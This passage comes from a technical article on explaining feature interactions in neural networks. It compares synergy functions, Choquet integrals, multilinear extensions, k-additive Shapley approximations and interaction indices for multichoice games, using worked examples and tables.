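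| (1.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The synergy function is never negative for this network, even though the features are redundant between levels 1 and 2. It measures the interaction from the baseline up to $x$, so a redundancy at higher levels appears as a fall from 1 to 0. The synergy function is 1 at (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and 0 at (2, 2), so its mixed difference is $0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$, which recovers the redundancy. This works for any two levels of each feature, because the parts of the output that depend on only one feature cancel out.

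#### Why there is only one synergy function

The uniqueness theorem for dividends by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also covers features that can take any value. When every group gets a score, only the synergy function satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: this is efficiency under another name, applied to the scores of all groups.
- Null feature: if the output never varies with a feature, every group containing that feature scores 0.
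- Linearity of zero-valued functions: if a group scores 0 for one model, adding that model to another does not change the group's score for the other.
- Baseline test for interactions: if the output stays constant however the features in a group vary, while all other features are at the baseline, the group scores 0.

In a game with graded participation, a feature counts as null only if it has no effect at any of its values, whereas in a game with two states per feature, it counts as null if switching it on or off has no effect.

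The proof starts with small groups and works up to larger ones. For a group $S$, $f_S$ is the model with every feature outside $S$ held at the baseline. The difference $f - f_S$ is zero whenever those other features are at the baseline, so $S$ has a score of 0 for $f - f_S$ by the baseline test. $S$ therefore has the same score for $f$ as for $f_S$ by the linearity axiom.

Since $f_S$ does not vary with any feature outside $S$, only groups inside $S$ can have non-zero scores for it. Completeness makes those scores add up to $f(x_S) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. If $S$ is a single feature, this determines its score. If $S$ is a pair, this determines the sum of three scores, and two of them are already known, so the pair's own score follows. The same reasoning applies to larger groups.

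A corollary is that every function splits in exactly one way into pure interactions. A pure interaction of a group varies with exactly the features in that group and is 0 whenever any of them is at its baseline. For the two-unit network, the split is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \max(0,\,x_1-1) + \max(0,\,x_2-1) + \phi_{\{1,2\}}(x_1,x_2).$$

The formula, which Mase and colleagues call the anchored decomposition, predates the axioms and goes back at least to work by the mathematician Ilya Sobol' in 1969. They also note that a function can be decomposed in many ways, so the uniqueness depends on what one requires of the parts.

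*Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* (2024) treats the anchored decomposition as one case of a more general scheme. Another case is the ANOVA decomposition, which averages over the other features instead of fixing them at a baseline. If the features of the two-unit network are independent and equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, the pair's ANOVA term is 0 at (1, 1) and −1/3 at (2, 2), whereas the synergy function gives 1 and 0.

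The two decompositions give different values for the interaction at a single point, but they agree on how much the features interact when they move from one level to another. Both give a mixed difference of 1 when the features rise from 0 to 1, and of −1 when they rise from 1 to 2. These differences are a safer description of the network than either decomposition's value at a single point.

The baseline matters in the same way. With a baseline of (1, 1), the synergy function at (2, 2) is −1 instead of 0. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn require the baseline to represent the absence of the features. They accept that some models may have no such input, and say that methods of this kind may be a poor choice for those models.

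#### What the reply achieves

The synergy function shows that the information lost in a single on/off explanation can be recovered from the explanations of all inputs, because each includes the model's output at the input it explains. Even single-feature scores can distinguish the two models once the input varies. At (1.5, 1.5), for example, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1 in the two-unit network and 0.75 in the linear model.

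The explanation at (2, 2) is no better than before and gives no reason to check (1, 1). Explaining every combination is rarely practical, since ten features with three levels each have 59,049 combinations. A single pair has only nine if the other features are fixed. Enouen and Liu describe a faster method, FastSHAP, which trains a second model to estimate the Shapley values of any input directly, so explaining many inputs takes little computation after training.

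Each on/off explanation uses a separate game. In the game for (1, 1), a feature with value 1 is fully present, while in the game for (2, 2), no coalition contains a feature with value 1. Comparing the values 1 and 2 within a single game requires players that can participate partially.

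## The Choquet integral and other ways to fill in partial participation

The simplest way to let features participate partially is to keep the on/off game and add a formula for the levels in between. Each feature then has a participation level from 0, its baseline value, to 1, its full value. A formula that matches the on/off game whenever every level is 0 or 1 is called an extension of the game. The two best known are the Choquet integral and the multilinear extension.

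### The Choquet integral

Gustave Choquet introduced his integral in 1953, using capacities. A capacity is a monotone game, meaning that adding a player never lowers the worth. By convention, the empty coalition is worth 0 and the full coalition is worth 1. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022) note in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* that the formula works for any game in which the empty coalition is worth 0. It therefore applies to a model once the baseline output is subtracted, even if the model's output falls when a feature appears.

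To compute the integral, sort the levels from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(d)}$, and set $x_{(0)} = 0$. Then

$$C(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \bigl(x_{(j)} - x_{(j-1)}\bigr)\, v(\{(j), \dots, (d)\}).$$

In the three-feature game from the first section, suppose features 1, 2 and 3 have levels 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2.

- All three features reach level 0.2, and together they are worth 3, which gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.
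- Features 1 and 2 continue to 0.5, and together they are worth 4, which gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.
- Feature 2 continues alone to 0.8 and is worth 1, which gives 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

The integral is the total, 2.1. An equivalent formula uses the dividends:

$$C(x) = \sum_{S} m(S)\, \min_{i \in S} x_i.$$

Here that is $0.5 + 0.8 + 2 \times 0.5 - 0.2 = 2.1$. *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2007) uses this form. In combinatorial optimization, the same construction is called the Lovász extension.

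The integral is linear as long as the ranking of the levels stays the same. *Enabling Explainable Fusion in Deep Learning with Fuzzy Integral Neural Networks* (2019) therefore describes it as a collection of weighted sums, one for each ranking. Two features have two rankings and ten have 3,628,800, but all the weights come from the same $2^d$ worths.

### A degree of presence or a chance of presence

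Take a two-feature AND, which is worth 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Its only non-zero dividend is 1, for the pair. At levels 0.5 and 0.8, the Choquet integral is the smaller level, 0.5. The multilinear extension, which Guillermo Owen introduced, uses products instead of minimums:

$$M(x) = \sum_{S} m(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

This gives $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

The two numbers measure different things. The Choquet integral treats a level as a degree of presence, so someone with half the flour and 80% of the eggs for a cake can bake half a cake. In the multilinear extension, a level is the probability that a feature is fully present. If the flour has a 50% chance of arriving and the eggs independently have an 80% chance, the chance of a whole cake is 40%. Marichal and Mathonet use the same model of independently joining players to define weighted versions of the Banzhaf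 index.

If we treat each feature's participation level as the probability of keeping it, and mask features independently at random, the network's average output is exactly the multilinear extension. Each run keeps or masks every feature completely, so the average doesn't measure how the network responds to an image patch at half brightness.

The Choquet integral can also be written as an average over corners. We draw a single number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and include every feature whose level is at least that high. In the AND example, both features are present when the number is 0.5 or less, so the average worth is 0.5. This differs from the multilinear extension only in using one draw for all the features instead of a separate draw for each.

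Both extensions average the corner outputs, so they can't go above the highest or below the lowest, but a network can. For example, if a unit responds to medium brightness but outputs 0 for both black and white, both extensions give 0 at every brightness.

### Why synergy acts like a minimum and redundancy like a maximum

A two-feature OR is worth 1 when at least one feature is present. Its dividends are 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair, so its Choquet integral is

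$$x_1 + x_2 - \min(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

The same identity works for any game with no interactions among three or more features. Pelegrina and colleagues write the integral of such a game as

$$C(x) = \sum_i x_i\Bigl(\phi_i - \tfrac12 \sum_{j \ne i} |I_{ij}|\Bigr) + \sum_{I_{ij} > 0} I_{ij} \min(x_i, x_j) + \sum_{I_{ij} < 0} |I_{ij}| \max(x_i, x_j),$$

where $\phi_i$ is a Shapley value, $I_{ij}$ is a pair's Shapley interaction index, and the last two sums count each pair once.

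Under the Choquet integral, the less active feature limits the joint effect when features are synergistic, so raising the other feature in the AND from 0.8 to 1 leaves the integral at 0.5. When features are redundant, the more active feature is enough, so raising the weaker feature in the OR from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves the integral at 0.8. The multilinear extension instead predicts a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 for the AND and from 0.9 to 0.94 for the OR. Running the network at partial levels can show which prediction, if either, is closer.

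### The interaction index as an average derivative

The Shapley interaction index can be calculated from either extension. A mixed derivative is the mixed difference for very small steps, divided by the product of the step sizes. For a group $G$,

$$I(G) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial^{|G|} M}{\partial x_G}(t, \dots, t)\, dt = \int_{[0,1]^d} \frac{\partial^{|G|} C}{\partial x_G}(x)\, dx.$$

Tsai and colleagues describe the first integral, which averages the multilinear extension's mixed derivative along the diagonal, where all features have the same level. For the three-feature game, the extension is $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2 - x_1x_2x_3$, and the mixed derivative for features 1 and 2 is $2 - x_3$. The pair's index is the average of this derivative as $x_3$ goes from 0 to 1, which is 1.5.

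Averaging over the whole cube of levels gives the Banzhaf interaction index instead. For example, feature 1's derivative, $1 + 2x_2 - x_2x_3$, averages 5/3 on the diagonal and 1.75 over the cube.

The second integral does cover the whole cube, but it applies to the Choquet integral. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018) use this result in *An interaction index for multichoice games* and extend it to a Choquet integral on several levels. The result cannot be taken quite literally, because the Choquet integral is piecewise linear, so its mixed derivative is 0 wherever it exists and an ordinary average would always be 0. The interaction is concentrated where levels tie and the slopes jump.

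The solution is to use differences. Let feature 3 stay at a level $z$ while features 1 and 2 move between 0 and 1. The Choquet integral then has a mixed difference of

$$(4 - z) - 1 - 1 + 0 = 2 - z.$$

Averaging over all values of $z$ gives 1.5 again. With more features, each of the others gets its own random level.

Both routes give the same index because they multiply each dividend by the same fraction, $1/(r+1)$, where $r$ is the number of features in the dividend's group besides those in $G$. On the diagonal, the product of these features' levels is $t^r$, which averages $1/(r+1)$. The smallest of $r$ independent random levels has the same average. Grabisch's 1997 formula also uses this fraction.

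The average in this result is over the extension's values at partial levels, which may differ from the network's, so the index can still misstate how features interact in the network at those levels. Consider $f = x_1 x_2 \max(0,\, 10x_3 - 9)$, with all features between 0 and 1. At the corners, $f$ is a three-feature AND, so features 1 and 2 have an index of 0.5. But they interact in $f$ only when feature 3 is above 0.9. Their mixed difference, averaged over all levels of feature 3, is 0.05, a tenth of the index.

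### Assumptions in place of observations

For the two-unit network, a feature value of 2 corresponds to level 1, so each feature's level is half its value. The pair's dividend is 0, so the two extensions are identical. Both equal $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, the linear model that has the same on/off explanations as the network. When $x_1$ is half on and $x_2$ is off, both extensions give 0.5, but the network's output is 0.

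So an extension built from corners adds assumptions but no new observations. Because the two extensions use the same corner outputs, agreement between them is not evidence that they are right. The AND example shows how much functions with the same corner outputs can differ elsewhere. The table compares the extensions with a single network unit, $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which has the same outputs at all four corners.

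| Levels | Choquet integral | Multilinear extension | Network unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The Choquet integral and networks with units of this kind are both piecewise linear, but their slopes change in different places. With two features, the integral's slope can change only where the levels are equal, while this unit's slope changes where they add up to 1.

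#### Halving every level

If we halve all the levels, every gap between them halves, and so does the Choquet integral. Using the integral therefore assumes that the network's output halves too, which is easy to test. A network with biases, the constants that a unit adds to its weighted inputs, will usually fail. In the two-unit network, the biases are −1 and −3. Going from (2, 0) to (1, 0) lowers the output from 1 to 0 instead of 0.5. Going from (2, 2) to (1, 1) does halve it, from 2 to 1, so a single check could be misleading. Halving again, to (0.5, 0.5), gives 0 instead of 0.5.

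Sundararajan and colleagues' experiment with gradually brightened photographs tests the same assumption on a real network. When every pixel has the same level, the Choquet integral changes linearly from its value for the black image to its value for the full one, so it would not have reproduced the early levelling-off in GoogleNet's scores.

Networks without biases can pass the test, and a few are exact Choquet integrals. For example, $\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$ equals $x_1 - \min(x_1, x_2)$. But a network can pass without being a Choquet integral. The output of the unit $\max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$ also halves when its inputs are halved, but the Choquet integral built from its values at the corners is $2x_1 - \min(x_1, x_2)$. At $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 1$, the unit outputs 0 and the integral gives 0.5.

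### Fitting simpler games to estimate Shapley values

One use of the Choquet integral in machine learning avoids the problem of partial levels because every feature is either fully present or fully absent. It fits a $k$-additive game, in which no group of more than $k$ features has a nonzero dividend. With ten features, a general game has up to 1,023 nonzero dividends and a 2-additive game has at most 55, so the 2-additive game can be fitted with fewer model runs.

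In their method kADD-SHAP, Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch fit a $k$-additive Choquet integral to a sample of coalitions and read off its Shapley values. In tests on diabetes and red wine data, with neural networks and random forests, it needed fewer coalitions than KernelSHAP to approximate the Shapley values. But they only evaluate the integral at corners, where it equals the game's worth, so the multilinear extension would give the same numbers.

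The method gives exact Shapley values if $k$ equals the number of features and the sample contains every coalition. With a smaller $k$, the values may not be exact. Suppose a model outputs 1 when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise, ignoring feature 4. The Shapley values are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Fitting a 2-additive game to all 16 coalitions, with the equal weights that kADD-SHAP uses, gives 5/16 to each of the first three features and 1/16 to feature 4.

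In *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2026) solve this with different weights. Their method, SVAkADD, gives a coalition of $s$ features the weight $1/\binom{d-2}{s-1}$, which makes the example come out exactly right. They prove that the method recovers the Shapley values from all coalitions for $k$ = 1, 2 and 3, even when the game is far from $k$-additive, and conjecture the same for larger $k$.

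The conjecture follows from what Tsai and colleagues proved about Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap uses the same weights apart from a constant factor, so the two methods fit the same game. As with pairs, splitting each group's Faith-Shap score equally among its members gives the Shapley values, for any $k$.

In practice, the sample contains only some of the coalitions. On games with 9 to 14 players from six datasets, SVAkADD usually did best with $k = 3$ and converged slowly with $k = 1$ or $k = 2$. With $k = 3$, it converged faster than KernelSHAP on four of the datasets: census incomes, images, wine and personality questionnaires. KernelSHAP did better on Titanic passengers and breast cancer until the sample was large enough for SVAkADD to catch up. With very few model runs, some of the other methods had smaller errors than SVAkADD.

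The fitted game also contains interactions, which Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier did not study. These can differ from the original game's Shapley interaction indices even when the sample includes every coalition. For the four-feature AND with $k = 2$, the fit gives each pair Faith-Shap's score of 0.3, while the Shapley interaction index is 1/3.

### Networks made of Choquet integrals

The assumptions stop being a problem if the Choquet integral is the model itself. Bresson, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Representation and Learning of Hierarchical 2-additive Choquet Integrals*, build networks from layers that compute

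$$C(u) = \sum_i a_i u_i + \sum_{i<j} \bigl(b_{ij} \min(u_i, u_j) + c_{ij} \max(u_i, u_j)\bigr),$$

where all the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

Such a layer can represent preferences that a weighted sum cannot. Suppose a buyer prefers a car that scores 0.4 on both price and comfort to any car that scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. A weighted sum can represent this only if both weights are below 0.4, but the weights have to add up to 1. A Choquet integral can represent it if each criterion alone is worth less than 0.4. If each is worth 0.3, for example, the balanced car scores 0.4 and the others score 0.3.

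The network also learns a smooth curve that can only rise, which turns each raw feature into a level, so half of a feature's maximum value need not count as level 0.5. The table shows classification errors on four of the nine datasets. In the "tree" version, integrals first combine related features and then combine the results.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | One integral | One integral, learned levels | Tree, learned levels | Ordinary network |
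|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 11.0% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Computer hardware | 9.1% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Fuel economy | 9.0% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 8.2% | 11.3% |
| Titanic survival | 20.2% | 19.2% | 19.3% | 19.4% | 18.2% |

Restricting the model to Choquet integrals hurts performance only slightly on most of these small datasets. The tree helped most for car evaluation, the only one of the four datasets that already had a tree. Bresson and colleagues made up the other three trees.

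Learned levels do not work for every function. In the two-unit network, raising either feature alone from 0 to 1 has no effect, so a value of 1 would have to count as level 0. Raising both to 1 would then have no effect either, but it actually raises the network's output to 1.

In a single Choquet layer, the indices can be computed exactly, without sampling. A feature's Shapley value is $a_i$ plus half the sum of the $b$ and $c$ weights that involve it, and a pair's interaction index is $b_{ij} - c_{ij}$. A minimum and a maximum with equal weights add up to a plain sum, which has no interaction, so $b_{ij}$ alone does not measure synergy. The corners determine a Choquet integral completely, so an on/off explanation of one layer, with the learned levels as its inputs, loses no information.

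When Choquet integrals are stacked in layers, the indices are still exact for each integral, but on/off scores for the whole model again don't determine its output at partial levels. If the first layer averages features 1 and 2 and the second takes the minimum of that average and feature 3, the model is $\min\bigl((x_1 + x_2)/2,\, x_3\bigr)$, which outputs 0.5 at levels 1, 0 and 0.5. The Choquet integral built from the whole model's corners is $\tfrac12\min(x_1, x_3) + \tfrac12\min(x_2, x_3)$, which gives 0.25 at the same levels.

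#### Choquet layers for image concepts

*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) uses two such layers to classify images. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scores how well the image matches each concept, such as "muzzle" or "license plate". The scores are rescaled so that the lowest in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The first layer combines the concept scores into eight nodes, and the second turns the nodes into class scores. The exact Shapley values describe each concept's contribution to a node, not to the final class.

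CHOQOLATE was the most accurate of the interpretable methods tested on two of four datasets and second on the other two. All of the methods had low accuracy on the dataset of 200 bird species, where CHOQOLATE reached 34.2% and the best alternative 35.8%.

Editing the weights changes the model's predictions directly, because the weights are the model. Kazmierczak and colleagues did this on a bird dataset where the background is a misleading clue. They set every first-layer weight involving a background concept to zero and rescaled the rest, which raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 46.5% to 68.3% without retraining. The same edit for gender concepts in a dataset of celebrity faces raised worst-group accuracy from 23.9% to 37.8%, though a method that retrains with group labels reached 47.2%. The gains on both datasets varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations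 of 10 to 12 percentage points.

The drawback is that a higher concept score can never lower a node's value, so the explanations can mention only concepts that are present. If the model favours "car" partly because no ears are visible, the explanations omit that reason. A layer like this cannot represent even the three-feature game, because feature 3 lowers the output when the other two are present.

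The other limit is size, because a node with $M$ inputs has $M^2$ weights, or about 51,000 for the 226 concepts in the bird species data. Kazmierczak and colleagues say this rules out the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a network's activations. These are much more numerous, and with 20,000 of them, one node would need 400 million weights.

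## Games with several levels of participation

One can run the network at the partial levels and record its outputs instead of filling in those levels with a formula. These outputs, minus the baseline output, define a multichoice game. In such a game, each player takes one of the participation levels $0, 1, \dots, k$, and every combination of levels has a worth, which is 0 when everyone is at level 0. Hsiao and Raghavan introduced these games in 1993, and ordinary on/off games are the case $k = 1$. For a network, the analyst chooses the levels, such as the baseline value, the input value and the point halfway between them.

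The two-unit network gives the following game with $k = 2$:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ | $x_2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The same nine numbers appear in an example from decision analysis. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2019), in *Interaction indices for multichoice games*, describe someone who judges a technical system on latency and quality. On each criterion, level 0 means the system fails, level 1 that it does moderately well and level 2 that it succeeds completely. The judge is intolerant at low levels, where a moderate score is worth nothing if the system fails the other criterion. At high levels the judge is tolerant and accepts a moderate score on one criterion if the system fully meets the other.

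### Competing Shapley values

On/off games have one Shapley value, but multichoice games have several. Klijn, Slikker and Zarzuelo (1997), in *Characterizations of a Multi-Choice Value*, discuss three, each of which scores every level of every player:

- Hsiao and Raghavan put weights on the levels, which someone has to choose.
- Van den Nouweland and colleagues let the players' steps arrive in random order, with each player's first step before the second, and average what each step adds.
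- Derks and Peters divide every dividend equally among the steps needed to obtain it.

The last two rules disagree even in a tiny example. An airline has a passenger division with small planes and a cargo division with small and large ones. Small planes need a runway of length 1, large planes need one of length 2, and the cost equals the length. When both divisions use all their planes, the runway costs 2, which the rules divide as follows:

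| | Passenger, small planes | Cargo, small planes | Cargo, large planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Nouweland and colleagues | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Derks and Peters | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Klijn and colleagues then give the passenger division a second level, which adds no cost because the division owns no large planes. The division's bill rises from 1/3 to 1/2 under the rule of van den Nouweland and colleagues but stays at 1/2 under the rule of Derks and Peters. In a network, the first rule would likewise change a feature's score if an extra level were added above the point where the feature stops mattering.

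The rule of Derks and Peters also depends on the choice of levels. Suppose a network outputs 1 when both of its features are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that feature 2 has an idle middle level, so it counts as present only at level 2. The rule then splits the single dividend equally over three steps, one from feature 1 and two from feature 2, so feature 2 gets 2/3 of the credit. Without the idle level, each feature would get half.

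*Toward a consensus on extended Shapley values for multi-choice games* (Lowing and Techer, 2025) reports that the relationships between these values are still unclear and that no existing solution reconciles them. It proposes a family of values that lies between two of the existing ones. Anyone who builds an interaction index on a graded Shapley value therefore has to choose which value to start from.

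### The signed interaction index

Ridaoui and colleagues start from a value of their own, which gives each feature one score instead of one per level. Their signed interaction index extends it to groups. For a group $G$,

$$I_s(G) = \sum_{y} \frac{z!\,q!}{(z+q+1)!} \sum_{L \subseteq G} (-1)^{|G|-|L|}\, v(k_L,\, 0_{G \setminus L},\, y).$$

$y$ runs over every combination of levels of the features outside the group, $z$ is the number of those features at level 0, and $q$ is the number at the top level $k$. The inner sum is the group's mixed difference between level 0 and level $k$. With two levels, the formula reduces to the Shapley interaction index.

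For a pair of features in a game with one other feature and levels 0, 1 and 2, the mixed differences get weights of 1/2, 1 and 1/2. The weights add up to 2, so the index is a sum rather than an average, and it tends to grow as the grid gets finer. Dividing by $k^{d-g}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $g$ is the size of the group, turns it into an average.

The middle levels of the other features can make the index more accurate. In the function $x_1x_2\max(0,\,10x_3-9)$ from the previous section, features 1 and 2 have an on/off index of 0.5 but an average mixed difference of 0.05 over all levels of feature 3. The signed index, divided as above, is 0.25 with three equally spaced levels and 0.125 with five.

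#### What the invariance axiom does

Only this index satisfies six axioms. Linearity and symmetry are the same as for on/off games. Recursion is too, except that "always present" now means always at the top level. The other three are new or changed:

- Null: if a feature has no effect at any level, every group that contains it scores 0.
- Invariance: moving all of a feature's effects up by one level, with the last step wrapping round to the first, does not change the scores of groups that contain the feature.
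- Efficiency: the scores of single features add up to the total of $v(x + 1) - v(x)$ over all cells of the grid, where $x + 1$ means that every feature has gone up one level.

*An axiomatisation of the Banzhaf value and interaction index for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2018) explains invariance as the requirement that a value not depend on position on the grid. A feature that raises the output by 1 between levels 0 and 1 must get the same score as one that raises it by 1 between levels 1 and 2.

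For a pair of features with three levels each, the grid has four cells, one for each combination of a one-level step in feature 1 and a one-level step in feature 2. By linearity and the null axiom, the pair's score is a weighted sum of the cells' mixed differences. The weights could still differ between cells, but invariance makes all four equal.

Adding the four mixed differences with equal weights cancels every output that involves a middle level, leaving only the outputs at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). The output at (1, 1), for example, appears in all four differences, with a plus sign in two and a minus sign in two.

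In larger games, too, the group's own members enter the index only at level 0 and at the top level, while the features outside the group enter at every level. In the two-criteria example no feature is outside the pair, so the index equals the on/off score of 0, the same as for the linear model $(x_1+x_2)/2$. The graded game contains enough information to tell the two models apart, but the pair's index doesn't use it.

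Ridaoui and colleagues call this result counterintuitive because the two criteria clearly interact. Their Banzhaf version keeps the invariance axiom and also gives 0.

Invariance is reasonable for measuring how much a feature matters over its whole range, but it is poorly suited to finding the levels at which two features of a network interact, because the axiom requires the index to be the same whatever those levels are. Dropping the axiom alone would not prevent cancellation, since any linear index of the pair is a weighted sum of four mixed differences, and for any choice of weights, some set of non-zero interactions makes that sum 0.

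### The index as a sum over cells

Ridaoui and colleagues also prove that the signed index is a sum of ordinary Shapley interaction indices, one for each cell. Within a cell, every feature has only a lower and an upper level, so the cell is an on/off game with its lower corner as the baseline. This explains the weights of 1/2, 1 and 1/2. A middle level of the other feature is the top of one cell and the bottom of the next, so it gets a weight of 1/2 from each.

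In the example, the cell indices are the mixed differences 1, 0, 0 and −1. Reporting all four shows both the synergy (1) and the redundancy (−1), which cancel in the sum.

Here the scores of the single features reflect the interaction better than the score of the pair does. Raising feature 1 from 0 to 2 increases the network's output by 1, 2 or 1 when feature 2 is at level 0, 1 or 2, respectively. Weighting these increases by 1/2, 1 and 1/2 gives feature 1 a score of 3. In the linear model the increase is always 1, so the score is 2. The difference comes from the interaction at the middle level of feature 2.

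However, the scores no longer add up to the change in the network's output. The two features' scores sum to 6, or 3 after dividing by $k^{d-1} = 2$, while the output rises by only 2 from the baseline to the input. The efficiency axiom sets the sum of the scores equal to a total over the grid rather than to this change in output.

#### A Choquet integral in every cell

To get values between the grid points, Ridaoui and colleagues use a separate Choquet integral inside each cell. If $a$ is the lower corner of the cell that contains $x$, then

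$$C(x) = v(a) + C_a(x - a),$$

where $C_a$ is the Choquet integral of that cell's on/off game. They prove that the signed index can also be computed from this extension. After division by $k^{d-g}$, it is the group's mixed difference between level 0 and level $k$, averaged over all levels of the other features, including those between the grid points.

For the two-unit network, this extension is exact in the two cells without interaction. In the other two, it bends in different places from the network. It gives 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), where the network outputs 0, and 1.5 at (1.5, 1.5), where the network outputs 2. Adding the middle level reduces the average error over the square from 1/4, for the Choquet integral built from the corners alone, to 1/12, but the largest error is still 1/2.

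### The absolute interaction index

To stop opposite interactions from cancelling, Ridaoui and colleagues define a second index, which adds up the sizes of the mixed differences and ignores their signs:

$$I_a(G) = \sum_{x:\; x_i < k \text{ for all } i \in G} \frac{z!\,q!}{(z+q+1)!}\; \bigl|\Delta_G v(x)\bigr|.$$

The mixed difference $\Delta_G v(x)$ now covers a single step, in which each member of the group goes up one level from $x$. Again, $z$ and $q$ are the numbers of features outside the group at level 0 and at the top level, respectively. The example gives $1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2$ and the linear model gives 0, so this index does distinguish them.

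An index with absolute values cannot be linear, so it needs other axioms. There are seven, and invariance is one of them. Two replace linearity:

- Conic combination: for games whose dividends are all non-negative, the index of a sum is the sum of the indices, and multiplying a game by a positive number multiplies its index.
- Decomposition: for two such games, the index of their difference is the difference of their indices, provided that the difference has no negative mixed differences for the group or for any set of features outside it.

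The signs disappear because of a third axiom, marginal contribution. It requires a group to have the same score in two games if its mixed differences have the same absolute values everywhere. For any game, the proof constructs another whose mixed differences have the same absolute values but are never negative. The index behaves as if it were linear on that second game, so only the weights remain to be found.

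The last three axioms determine the weights, using games that are worth 1 at a single combination of levels and 0 at all others. The first makes features at the top level interchangeable with each other, and likewise features at level 0. The second requires the total score of the top-level features to equal that of the level-0 features. The third, calibration, sets the scale by making the top-level total 1 when no feature is at level 0.

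Ridaoui and colleagues conclude that the value of 2 reveals a synergy between the criteria. That goes too far, because a pure redundancy can score 2 as well. Both indices use the same weights, so one can combine them to find out how much of each kind there is. Half the sum of the absolute and signed indices is the total of the positive mixed differences, and half the absolute index minus half the signed one is the total size of the negative ones. For two features with levels 0, 1 and 2:

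| Model | Signed | Absolute | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two-unit network | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(1,\, x_1+x_2) + \max(0,\, x_1+x_2-3)$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reporting both indices is therefore much better than reporting either one alone, but it still doesn't show where on the grid the interactions are. Because of invariance, the fourth model must have all the same scores as the two-unit network, even though it has the opposite pattern, with redundancy at low levels and synergy at high ones.

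If an analyst represents absence by averaging over random draws from the data, each mixed difference contains some sampling error. Taking absolute values also prevents positive and negative errors from partly offsetting each other, as they do in the signed index. The errors therefore accumulate, and a model without interactions can get a clearly positive score. A finer grid has more cells that can contribute such errors.

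### A separate index for each step

An older index by Grabisch and Labreuche avoids cancellation by not adding the cells together. It has a separate interaction for each combination of levels that a group can reach, so a pair with three levels each has four interactions, one for each cell. In their example, the levels −1, 0 and 1 stand for unsatisfactory, neutral and satisfactory scores. The same framework covers votes in which people can abstain. For the two-unit network, the four interactions are 1, 0, 0 and −1.

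Their index also satisfies efficiency in its ordinary form. Each one-level step of each feature gets a score, and the scores add up to the output with every feature at its highest level minus the output with every feature at its lowest. In the two-unit network, each of the four steps gets 1/2, for a total of 2.

Its drawback is that it averages only over combinations in which each feature outside the group is at its lowest or highest level. For the function $x_1x_2\max(0,\,10x_3-9)$, the interactions of features 1 and 2 therefore add up to 0.5 however many levels the grid has, just as in the on/off game. The signed index has the opposite weakness, since it uses every level of the features outside the group but only the lowest and highest levels of those inside it.

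Ridaoui and colleagues have a different reason for rejecting the older index. They want one number for each group. For explaining a network, that seems less important than seeing the pattern across levels. The two approaches are easy to combine by taking the mixed difference for each cell of the pair, averaging it over all levels of the other features with the weights of the signed index, and leaving the results as a small table. With five levels, each pair has 16 numbers, so the 45 pairs of ten features have 720.

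### The cost of extra levels

A full on/off game with ten features takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ model evaluations. With five participation levels per feature, it takes $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$. At ten evaluations per second, the first game takes less than two minutes and the second more than eleven days.

Varying only two features at a time takes far fewer evaluations. If all other features stay at the baseline, 761 evaluations cover every pair among ten features at five levels each: one for the baseline, 40 for single features and 720 for pairs. But these evaluations don't show how a pair interacts when other features are present.

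Sampling is also possible because the signed index is a sum over cells. One can draw a random cell, then a coalition of the other features within that cell, and compute the pair's mixed difference from four evaluations. Averaging many draws estimates the signed index up to a known factor, and averaging their absolute values does the same for the absolute index. Sampling avoids evaluating the whole grid, but its accuracy depends on how much the mixed differences vary.

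### ORACLE: fitting a table of levels

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORACLE*, get their levels from data. Their method, also called ORACLE, fits an analysis of variance, the ANOVA decomposition mentioned earlier, to a grid of levels. It works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each feature into bins, which serve as its levels.
2. Run the network on a sample of data points and note the bins that each point falls into.
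3. Find the best least-squares fit to the outputs using a constant, a number for each bin of each feature, and a number for each combination of two features' bins.
4. Shift the numbers so that every row and column of each pair's table adds up to 0.

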